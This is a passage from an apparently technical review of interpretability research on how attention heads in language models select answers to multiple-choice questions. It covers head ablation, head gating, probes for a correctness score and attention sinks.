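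| Set to zero | 34.51% | 32.54% | 38.79% | 35.97% | 6.25 points |
| Replaced by their average | 33.54% | 27.87% | 37.21% | 37.57% | 9.70 points |
| Adjusted (CEDE) | 38.11% | 35.85% | 38.14% | 39.53% | 3.68 points |

A head's output is the sum of a fixed part, which is its average over many prompts, and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the varying part. The difference between these two rows therefore comes from the fixed part. On MMLU with the symbols A to D, accuracy is about one percentage point lower when the fixed part is kept. Across MMLU and the two RACE tests, keeping it lowers accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of test and symbols.

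A fixed output can thus affect accuracy even though its average net direct effect is zero. If C is correct and the rest of the model scores it 0.5 above A, a head that always adds 1 to A's score makes the model answer A. On other questions, the same head corrects an error by raising a correct A that was slightly behind, but if the rest of the model is unbiased, the head causes more errors than it corrects.

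CEDE, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, works on the varying part. If $v$ is a head's output on the current prompt and $\bar v$ its average over 1,000 questions with different symbols, the new output is

$$v' = v + \alpha\,\hat e\,(v-\bar v) = \bar v + (1+\alpha\,\hat e)(v-\bar v)$$

The weight $\hat e$ depends on the head's effect in the patching experiment and averages 1 over the 32 heads. With the paper's value of $\alpha = 20$, the formula as written enlarges the varying part about 21 times and leaves the fixed part unchanged. Accuracy on MMLU rose with all four symbol sets, most with Roman numerals, so the varying part must contain information about the correct answer. If some of the 32 are constant heads, this would support the idea that small variations in such heads help the model choose.

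There are good reasons to be cautious. The experiment used only Llama 2 7B, whose MMLU score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With Roman numerals, it scored 25.5% before any heads were altered, the same as it would get by always picking one numeral, so almost any disturbance might have helped. Yang and colleagues also didn't alter 32 randomly chosen heads for comparison.

### More than one set of heads can be enough

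Removing heads one at a time can miss those that have the same effect. Suppose two late heads each strengthen the leading letter, and either alone is enough. Removing one changes little, so each appears useless, although removing both would matter.

*Causal Head Gating*, by Nam, Conklin and colleagues, adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates, but not the model, to predict the right text. It does this twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. This pressure determines whether a gate ends up open or closed only for heads that don't affect the task.

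| Role | Gate with pressure to open | Gate with pressure to close | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | No change |

The researchers checked these predictions by removing heads in order of their scores, and performance fell, rose or stayed level as expected. They then repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. The figures below are for CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning.

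| Model | Heads facilitating in all ten runs | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 3.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 60.3% |

Most heads that help in one run are not needed in another. The paper concludes that the models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. For example, one run might keep the first of the two late heads and close the second, and the next might do the opposite. Roles varied less in mathematical reasoning, where 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run.

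Ranking heads by direct effect, as in the Chinchilla and Llama 3 shortlists, is reproducible because it measures what each head adds in a normal run. But other heads might produce the same answers if the shortlisted ones were missing.

In the gating results, the overall distribution of the three roles was almost the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models. But individual heads changed roles from run to run within a single model. So even if two models have similar shares of late or constant heads, some of those heads may not have a stable function.

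Because the study didn't sort heads by attention, it doesn't show whether late heads are mostly facilitating or constant heads mostly irrelevant. A variant of the method could help, because it trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct lost the ability to form plurals from an instruction (98% to 0%) but could still form them from examples (98% to 92%). Training the gates on multiple-choice questions, with letter answers as one version and written answers as the other, could isolate the heads that connect an option with its letter.

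### Random heads as a comparison

None of these studies removed the late heads or the constant heads as a group, and no other published experiment on multiple-choice questions seems to have done so. The closest is in *Listening to the Wise Few*, which ablated (removed) select-and-copy heads by setting to zero those whose QK-score accuracy was above chance. It compared the damage with that from removing equally many random heads, averaged over five draws. Removing the select-and-copy heads substantially lowered accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by DeepSeek, but in some cases removing random heads did about as much damage. The paper suggests that other heads may also take part in the decision. Since removing heads with such a clear function doesn't always do more damage than removing random ones, we can't assume that removing late or constant heads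 would.

Five random draws may also be too few. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) chose 12 sets of 100 heads in models that read images, based on the heads' attention to the relevant part of a picture. They then forced each set to attend to a particular region and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets clearly beat its random counterparts. With only one random set for comparison, an unlucky draw could have led someone to report a large effect.

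A second test, in which Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' attention to the image, gave a clearer result. Two of the sets did far more damage than any of 250 random sets. Both had been chosen by attention at the question tokens. In the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, no set chosen by attention at the last token did more damage than all the random sets it was compared with. For one of the two damaging sets, blocking attention at the last token alone had no effect, while blocking it at the question and the options had the full effect.

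The labels "late", "single-answer" and "constant" describe what a head does at the final token, but the same head also operates at every earlier token, where it may do something else entirely. Any damage from removing the head at every token may therefore come from losing its effect at earlier tokens. A fair test changes the head's output only at the final token.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is

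$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets of heads, the p-value can't fall below 0.048. Testing all three head types while keeping the overall chance of a false positive below 5% requires a p-value of about 0.017 or less for each type, which takes at least 59 random sets.

### Same-answer controls

Comparing a group of heads with random heads can show whether the group matters more, but not what it contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims about heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, removing five heads from Qwen damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the output of the most important head, L0 H0, on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. This could mean that the head carries information about whether to add or subtract.

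To check this, Quirke moved the head's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both questions required the same operation. The head had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt, not the operation. About eight of the 15 combinations of model and task went through the full set of controls, and no head in those combinations passed this test cleanly. Quirke points out that this doesn't prove such heads are absent, since the method had been shown to be sensitive only in simpler settings.

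Another control is to rank the heads by a rival explanation and compare that ranking with the original. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) did this for heads that supposedly cause social bias. In a Qwen model, a ranking based only on response length correlated at −0.95 with the bias ranking, and nine of the top ten "bias heads" were among the ten most associated with shorter responses. For the constant heads in Llama 3, which may only make the model answer with a letter, a suitable comparison would rank heads by how much they raise the total probability of the four letters.

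### Tests for late, single-answer and constant heads

To test whether late heads strengthen whichever letter is ahead, one could swap the state at Olmo's final token after layer 24 so that the leading letter changes from B to D, then check whether the late heads in the following layers raise D. A control would swap in the state from an unrelated question whose answer is also B, and the late heads should then continue to raise B. If their support for B drops as much as it did in the first swap, they are reacting to the disturbance and not to the letter.

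Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of removing late heads. If a head only widens the top letter's lead, removing it doesn't change which letter is on top, so the model could lose all of its late heads and still give the same answers. The effect would show up in the gap between the logits of the two highest-scoring letters.

The natural test for single-answer and constant heads is to compare setting a head's output to zero with replacing it with its average, a comparison that was informative in Llama 2. The average should be taken over prompts in which each letter is the correct answer equally often.

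| What the head contributes | Replace its output by the average | Set its output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed preference for B | No change | The model answers B less often |
| An equal boost for all four letters | No change | The letters lose probability to other tokens |
| Small variations that favor the correct letter | The correct letter's lead shrinks | The correct letter's lead shrinks |

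The last row can apply to either type, alone or with one of the other rows. Repeating the experiment with the labels Q, Z, R and X would show whether a preference for B depends on the letter or on its position as the second option.

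## What information sits at the positions these heads read

Removing a head shows whether the model needs it, but not where the answer could have been available to it. A head can only pass on information that the residual stream contains at the positions it attends to, and the causal mask prevents each position from receiving information from later text. These two limits alone rule out some explanations of how late, single-answer and constant heads help.

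### From label A to the final bracket

The table shows what the residual stream can contain at five positions in the planet prompt, where the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth.

| Position | Question first | Options first |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | The question | Neither the question nor any option |
| End of option A | The question and Venus | Venus |
| Label D | The question, Venus, Mercury and Mars | Venus, Mercury and Mars |
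| End of option D | The question and all four options | All four options |
| Final bracket | The question and all four options | The question and all four options |

When the question comes first, the end of option A can indicate whether Venus is correct, but label A can't. Lieberum and colleagues make an exception for label D because it follows the texts of the other three options.

The exception disappears when the options come before the question. Label D still follows Venus, Mercury and Mars, but at that position the model has not yet processed the question, which could be about the closest planet or the largest. In this order, only the question's tokens and those after it can contain the answer.

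Labels B and C are in between. With the question first, label C can indicate that A or B is correct, but if neither is, it can't distinguish C from D. Wong and colleagues found traces of such information in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where the residual stream at a label differed depending on whether the option just before it was correct. The questions had the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", so the difference might only reflect the correct option repeating a word from the question. On science questions, the pattern was much less clear.

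In the options-first column, the end of an option can still contain a guess about its correctness before the question appears, because the options can give hints, for example if three are similar and one stands out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models on the options alone and found that reasoning improved their accuracy about half the time.

### Consequences for each head type

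Late heads are in the best position to read useful information, because the tokens of "Answer: (" come after everything else in both formats. But the information takes several layers to reach those tokens, so a late head in an early layer may attend to the colon before other heads have moved anything useful there.

A single-answer head usually attends to a label, and most labels can't contain the answer. Suppose each of four heads attends to one label and adds 1 to that letter, unless the information at the label rules the letter out. These are the best results the heads could achieve when the question comes first and each letter is correct equally often.

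| Label the head attends to | Correct answers for which it adds 1 | Average net direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C and D | 0 |
| B | B, C and D | 0.06 |
| C | C and D | 0.13 |
| D | D | 0.19 |

If single-answer heads got their information from the labels, those that attend to D should rank highest and those that attend to A should not make the shortlist. The attention plots for Chinchilla's nine single-answer heads would allow a rough check of this. With the options first, all four scores are zero.

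A head fixed on the newline after an option does not have this limitation when the question comes first. The newline after option A can indicate whether A is correct, so a head that always attends there could also score 0.19. This advantage disappears too when the options come first, so any single-answer head that still helps must get the answer from its query or from the last few tokens.

A constant head that attends evenly to all four labels can carry the set of letters to the final bracket, but in the options-first format it can't carry the choice, because none of the labels contains information about it. When the question comes first, labels B to D can contain some of that information, but each makes up only a quarter of what the head reads.

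The labels can also reveal the answer in combination, as in the counting rule that Lieberum and colleagues suggest for one Chinchilla head. Under this rule, if C is correct, the number of earlier wrong options is 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. D gets no attention because it follows the correct option, so the head attends most to C. The model can't count wrong options before it has read the question, so moving the question to the end would be a simple test of this explanation.

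### When important text comes after the options

The causal mask limits what information each position can contain, but this might not matter if the model can make the whole comparison at the final token. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested this with reading comprehension questions, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Across 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is about the same as with no passage.

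The causal mask is the likely cause. In models such as BERT, where every token can attend to every other, the order changed accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. In the models with a causal mask, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Ok and Lee also ran each question with the passage first, saved the residual stream at the options, and copied it into the passage-last run. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, so the models use information about the passage when it is present at the option positions.

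Another of their results is weaker evidence than it looks. When they blocked attention from the options to a passage placed first, accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below what the models achieve without any passage. The block must therefore have disrupted the models in some way beyond hiding the passage's information.

The loss from putting the passage last was 22.4 points when A was correct and 9.9 when D was correct. The exception for label D can't explain this difference, because none of the options comes after the passage. Ok and Lee attribute the smaller loss for D to its closeness to the passage, but a tendency to answer D when unsure would produce the same pattern.

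Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, worked around the causal mask by giving models the prompt twice. On multiple-choice benchmarks, this helped more when the options came before the question, as one would expect if the models had otherwise read the options without having seen the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. In the second copy, every label comes after the whole question and all the options, so even label A can contain information about the answer. Repetition would therefore be a useful test for single-answer heads. If a head fixed on A gets its information from the label, it should help only if it reads the label in the second copy.

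### The correct-answer feature and the argument against it

A correct-answer feature would be a direction in the model's activations that represents how correct an option is. At the end of each option, the model would store a score along this direction, such as 0.1 after "Venus" and 0.9 after "Mercury". A head at the final bracket would then only have to attend to the option with the highest score and copy its letter.

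The Llama 3 study argues that this can't be the only way models answer multiple-choice questions. One reason is that an option's correctness can depend on later options. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't give the first hand a meaningful score before it has read the second.

A model could still solve this example by picking the highest score if it gave the first hand a neutral 0.5 and the second hand 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A harder case is a question that asks for the second-largest of 5, 9, 7 and a fourth number. The answer is 9 if the fourth number is 12, and 7 if it is 6. The scores for 9 and 7 must be the same in both prompts, because the model computes them before it reads the fourth number. No score at the end of option D can change which of the two is higher, so the model needs something other than a single score for each option.

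Important details can also come after all the options. If the planet prompt ended with "Leave out the smallest planet", the answer would change from Mercury to Venus, but the scores at the ends of those options would already be fixed. In the options-first format, even the question comes after the options. Some Llama models still answer more than 90% of such questions correctly, so they must have another method.

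The author bases the empirical argument on the nearly identical head lists for the two formats. The author reasons that if the heads can't be using correct-answer features when the options come first, they probably don't depend mainly on those features when the question comes first either.

The author cautions that models might still use a correct-answer feature in some cases, perhaps to support another mechanism. The feature might act indirectly, through heads that a ranking by direct effect would miss, or the same heads might use it in one format and something else in the other. The last possibility is the most serious, because the head lists would be the same even if the feature were the main mechanism whenever the question comes first.

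### A correctness score that changes the answer

Wong and colleagues looked for information about correctness at the newline after each option. They ran Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with the question first, on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and on the color questions. For each layer, they used 90% of the science questions to train a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a direction in the activations, to tell correct options from incorrect ones. The probes worked well on the remaining 10% from the middle layers onward.

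The researchers then applied the probe to the color questions without retraining it. From layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, the correct option scored highest on every question, so the probe had learned more than a pattern specific to science questions.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the score. Suppose they swap the first two labels in the planet prompt, so that Venus becomes B and Mercury becomes A. The correct answer changes from B to A. They then insert the scores from the original run into the new run in one of two ways.

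If they match the options by text, Mercury gets the high score it had in the original run. It is the correct option in both runs, so little should change. If they match the options by letter, the high score for B goes to Venus and the low score for A goes to Mercury. A model that chooses the option with the highest score should then answer B.

The table gives the resulting change in the logit of the original answer, as a share of the difference between the two runs. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the logit returned to its original level.

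| Model | What the researchers swapped in the prompt | Scores matched by text | Scores matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Labels | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Option texts | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | Labels | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Option texts | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that it only measures how correct an option is. Matching by text replaces one high score with another, so it should have almost no effect whatever the score is tied to. Matching by letter gives a wrong option the high score, and the models tend to choose that option, as the correct-answer feature hypothesis predicts. The effect in Llama is large for a change along a single direction.

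The researchers also copied the whole residual stream at the newlines, not just the score. With the labels swapped and the options matched by text, this gave 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. Mercury is correct and second in the list in both runs, so its correctness and place can't explain why the models moved back toward B, and the newline must also contain the letter.

That differs from Chinchilla, where Lieberum and colleagues argued against the idea that the model copies letters forward into the option texts. It also explains how the correct-newline heads in Llama 3 could work, since the newline contains both the score needed to select an option and the letter needed to answer.

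### Choosing the option before the letter

In another experiment, Wong and colleagues trained probes to identify which of the four options was correct from the tokens after the last option. At the newline after option D, the probes succeeded in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", they did poorly until later layers, where their accuracy rose sharply.

Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the options might be labeled C, A, D and B, to find out whether the probes were detecting a letter or a place in the list. After the shuffle, probes at the newline following the last option still identified the correct option's place but not its letter, while probes near the final bracket identified only its letter. They conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then connect it with a letter.

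A head that attends to "Answer" or the colon in a middle layer may read little information about the choice, while a head that attends to the final bracket in a late layer can read the chosen letter.

The models may not use the choice at the newline after option D, though. When the researchers transferred the part of the residual stream that the four-way probes read, it had almost no effect at that newline or at "Answer", but a large effect at the final bracket. Intervening on the score at each option's own newline did change the answer. One explanation is that heads near the end compare the four scores directly and don't use the summary after option D. The evidence for this is limited, because the two interventions changed different numbers of directions at different positions, and the researchers warn against comparing them too closely.

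### How Claude finds the correct option

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the residual stream into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They calculated how much each pair of features, one in the query and one in the key, contributed to a head's attention.

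In their example, the question is when World War II ended and the options are 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attends to the tokens of the 1945 option because their queries match "correct answer" features there. The match is stronger when the context requires a multiple-choice answer, but the heads tend somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features at 1945 and strengthened them at another option, the model's answer changed.

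The "correct answer" features appear to come from features that represent 1945 as the year the war ended and from features on the question's own tokens. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the process further because their method left too much of the input unexplained. Even this partial account requires the question to come before the options, since otherwise no feature at 1945 could draw on the question.

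Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report the same mechanism for 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. Their "answer selection heads" have queries that encode the need for a multiple-choice answer. These heads attend more to the correct option, including the newline after it, and move that option's letter to the position they attend from. The notes are explicitly preliminary, and two-option questions are a weak test for single-answer heads, since a head that always attends to the same option would be right about half the time.

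In the open models they studied, Sun and colleagues found that decision heads mainly attend to the newlines that end the options, where the heads read two kinds of information. The first identifies the option and determines which letter the head copies. The second is a single direction that determines how much attention the option gets. In all four model families, raising the value along this direction at any chosen option made the model choose that option more often.

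These heads were first found in experiments on persuasion, so they might have mattered only there. A further test used BBQ, a benchmark in which an added sentence settles an ambiguous question. Copying the output of one decision head in Llama 3 8B from the run with the sentence to the run without it produced the correct answer in 44.6% of 500 cases, more often than copying the output of any other head in the model. The head therefore probably helps select answers in general.

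### Whether the findings conflict

The evidence from Llama, Qwen and Claude strongly suggests that correct-answer features play more than a minor part, but it all concerns cases where the model has the information it needs when it reads the options. The Llama 3 study shows that models can also answer when they lack that information at that point. These findings are compatible, even if the same heads are involved.

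Suppose an option's key consists of a part $x_i$ that represents the option's content and a correctness score $c_i$ along a direction $u$. Leaving out the effect of position, its dot product with the head's query $q$ is then

$$q \cdot k_i = q \cdot x_i + c_i\,(q \cdot u)$$

The term $q \cdot x_i$ compares the option's content with whatever the query contains about the question, as Lieberum and colleagues suggest the content gatherers do. This comparison works in both formats, because the final bracket always comes after the question. The term with $c_i$ helps only if the question comes first.

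In an example with invented numbers, the content term is 1 for Mercury and 0.4 for each of the other three planets, and the correctness term adds 2 for Mercury when the question comes first. If the head attends only to these four options, 82% of the attention goes to Mercury and 6% to each other planet when the question comes first. When the options come first, 38% goes to Mercury and 21% to each other planet. The head attends most to Mercury in both formats, so it could appear near the top of both lists, but the correctness term contributes only when the question comes first.

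In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of Claude's answer selection heads and found that it also responds to features marking other kinds of relevant content, such as the sentiment of a text. This suggests that real heads can select an option using several kinds of information, and so don't need the correct-answer feature on every prompt.

The argument that correct-answer features are not the only mechanism therefore holds. But they may still be the main one when the question comes first, and the similar head lists are not good evidence against that. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, one of the models in the Llama 3 study, changing the score alone restored most of the original answer's logit. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't prove that the model also relied on the score in the vocabulary task.

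A direct test would give the same model the same questions in both formats and replace the correctness score at every option with its average. If the heads switch between two sources of information, accuracy should fall with the question first and hardly change with the options first. Ranking the heads again after this change would also show which single-answer and constant heads depend on the score, since those that keep their rank must get the answer from somewhere else.

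## Fixed-position and recent-token heads in ordinary text

Luger and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are a small part of a language model's training data, so a whole head is unlikely to be devoted to them. Late and constant heads may be general types of head that researchers happened to find using lettered questions. Many heads attend to the nearest tokens in any text, and many others attend to an attention sink, usually the first token.

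### Heads that attend to a neighboring token

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, described heads of the first kind in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was the token just before or just after the current one. (They studied the encoder, the half of the model that reads the whole source sentence at once, so a head could also attend to the next token. In a language model, the causal mask rules that out.)

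The researchers used a method that traces each prediction back to the heads, and by this measure the positional heads were largely the ones that mattered most. They then gave every head a gate and trained the model with a penalty on open gates. In one English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads with hardly any loss in translation quality, and the positional heads were among the last removed. A head can therefore be useful even if it attends by position alone.

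On the planet prompt, a head that always attends to the previous token would attend from the final bracket to the colon, and so would count as a late head. But a late head need not always attend to the previous token. It only has to attend to the last few tokens from the end of the prompt, whereas Voita's criterion applies at every token of a text. A late head might attend to those tokens because they include the word "Answer", or because earlier heads have put information at the colon.

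A longer prompt ending would distinguish these cases. If the prompt ended with "Answer (one letter): (", a positional head would still attend the same number of tokens back, while a head that matches on "Answer" would attend further back.

Voita and colleagues also looked for heads that follow grammar, such as from a verb to its object. They faced a similar ambiguity because grammatically related words are often neighbors, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the most common distance for that relation. On one dataset, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, but the rule got 72%, so that head may only be positional. Nobody has made this comparison for late heads, and it would be impossible on prompts that all end with the same tokens.

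### How rotation lets a head attend by distance

The rotation described earlier for the QK-score turns each pair of entries in the queries and keys at a different speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57°) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show how a head can use this to attend to the previous token. Suppose that all keys are the same vector, and that each query is this vector turned back by one token's rotation. The rotation then lines up the query exactly with the key one token back and with no other. If the pairs all have length 1, the score at distance $d$ is

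$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{k} \cos\big(g_k\,(d-1)\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the speed of pair $k$. The table gives the scores for an invented head with three pairs, which turn by 1, 0.3 and 0.05 radians per token.

| Distance from the final bracket | Fastest pair alone | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the bracket itself) | 0.54 | 2.49 |
| 1 (the colon) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.49 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
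| 4 | −0.99 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.69 |

The fastest pair separates neighboring tokens best, but it has rotated almost a full turn by distance 7. The slower pairs distinguish that position from the target. If longer queries and keys make all the scores ten times as large, the colon gets more than 98% of the attention on a prompt as short as the planet question. The same construction works for any other distance.

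Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, seems to have learned something very close to this. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found a previous-token head in its first layer that relies mostly on the fastest pairs, and they report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B. They also prove that a head in a model without positional encoding can't learn this pattern, because it can't tell repeated tokens apart.

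In Gemma's first and last layers, they also found heads that always attend to the current token. The researchers wonder whether this is a "training 'bug'", since it seems pointless when the residual stream already carries that token's vector forward. A late head of this kind might still be useful, because at the final bracket it could strengthen a letter that is already ahead, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected of their amplification heads. It would do the same for any prediction that its value and output matrices happen to enlarge, without needing to detect a multiple-choice question. Nobody seems to have checked whether the late heads in Chinchilla or Llama 3 are of this kind.

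### Why heads rest on the first token

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether sinks form because attention weights have to add up to one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without this constraint, using a function that scores each token separately. About 2% of its heads had a sink, compared with 45% in the ordinary version, and the model predicted text almost as well as the ordinary one.

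Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why doing nothing would be useful for a head. Every head that attends to other tokens mixes their information into the current position. Over many layers and a long text, too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Heads that attend mostly to the first token slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning-of-text token, which serves as the sink.

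They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on only 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. This fits the mixing explanation but doesn't rule out others.

The first token suits this purpose because it can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the prompt affects it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, an early layer adds extreme values to a few entries of the first token's vector. Normalization then shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing, so the vector, and therefore the key, is nearly the same on every prompt. Heads whose queries point toward that key attend to the first token by default. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector jumps in length at the same layer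 where the sink appears.

The extreme values are not the only way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step, which cut the largest values from 3,818 to 520. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

Periods and newlines can become attention sinks through the same process as the first token. This matters for multiple-choice prompts because a newline follows every option. If a model used the newline after option A as a sink, a head that attended to it by default would look like a single-answer head when judged by raw attention.

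However, a newline that has become a full sink should hold little other information, because normalization removes most of the differences between sink tokens. Wong and colleagues found both a correctness score and a letter at the newlines in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so those newlines are probably not sinks, at least in the layers where heads read the answer from them.

### A resting head after weighting by value

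In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens, so value-weighted attention gives that token a much smaller share than raw attention does. In the two invented heads below, the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and every other token's has length 2.

| Head | Measure | First token | Last few tokens | All other tokens |
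|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | Attention | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resting | Value-weighted | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mostly resting | Attention | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Mostly resting | Value-weighted | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

By raw attention, both are constant heads that attend to the first token on every prompt. After weighting, the first head's figures total only 0.09, while those of a head that attended only to ordinary tokens would total 2. By weighted attention, the second is a late head.

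Heads like the second may be common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks bias certain heads toward nearby tokens. If so, a study that used raw attention could classify some heads as constant that Lieberum and colleagues would have called late.

The short values evidently matter because heads need a sink that adds almost nothing to their output. Gu and colleagues gave each head in a small model an additional key that didn't belong to any token and fixed its value at zero. About 73% of heads used this key as their sink, and none still used the first token. When the researchers fixed the value at a large vector instead, almost all heads stopped using the additional key, and many went back to the first token.

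*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value to zero in every head of two trained models hardly reduced performance. When the change applied only to heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, performance stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Removing the token itself, however, raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a model that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues had trained with the special token always in first place. The heads took no useful information from that token, but without it they had no harmless place to put their attention.

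A resting head adds so little to the residual stream that it can hardly have a large direct effect. Pure sink heads should therefore be missing from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 shortlists, even if they are common in the models. The three constant heads in Chinchilla also attend to the four labels, not the first token, and they do so when attention is weighted by value.

### Fixed-position heads that do add something

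Some sinks carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied vision transformers, which process pieces of an image instead of words. In one of them, DINOv2-G, they found two groups of sinks that look the same on an attention plot. In the first group, the value vectors were less than a fifth of the normal length, so the heads added little. In the second, the value vectors had normal length, and the heads added nearly the same vector at every position.

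Interventions supported this division. Setting the value to zero had little effect for sinks in the first group, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted the model. Sinks in the second group were sensitive to the removal of their value. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

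In a language model, the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later tokens, so its value vector is the same whatever text follows. A head that attends to this token can vary only how much of that vector it adds. In a vision transformer, by contrast, every position can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information about the whole image and pass it on.

This would still help with an answer. If the vector happened to favor B, the head could attend to the first token a little more when B was correct. But the information about which option was correct would have to come from the head's query at the final bracket, so some earlier head would already have found the answer. A sink later in the prompt, such as a newline after the options, could in principle hold more information.

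The post on the Llama 3 study doesn't define constant heads. Some of them could be heads that attend to a first token with a sizable value vector, which would be easy to check by measuring the lengths of the value vectors. Such heads would have almost the same output on every prompt, and they could have been listed only if the ranking didn't subtract the mean effect on the four letters.

### Sinks across model size, tuning and text

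Researchers have compared sinks across models much more systematically than the three head types. Gu and colleagues count the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{sink share} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{i,1} > \varepsilon\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, $T$ the length of the text, and $a^{(\ell,h)}_{i,1}$ the attention from position $i$ to the first token. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.3, instruction tuning makes little difference in three of the four models compared.

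| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |

The share was also about the same across the 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training text, and was still 91% when the researchers gave Llama 3 8B random tokens. It dropped to zero when they repeated one token throughout, because every position then has the same vector as the first, so none stands out.

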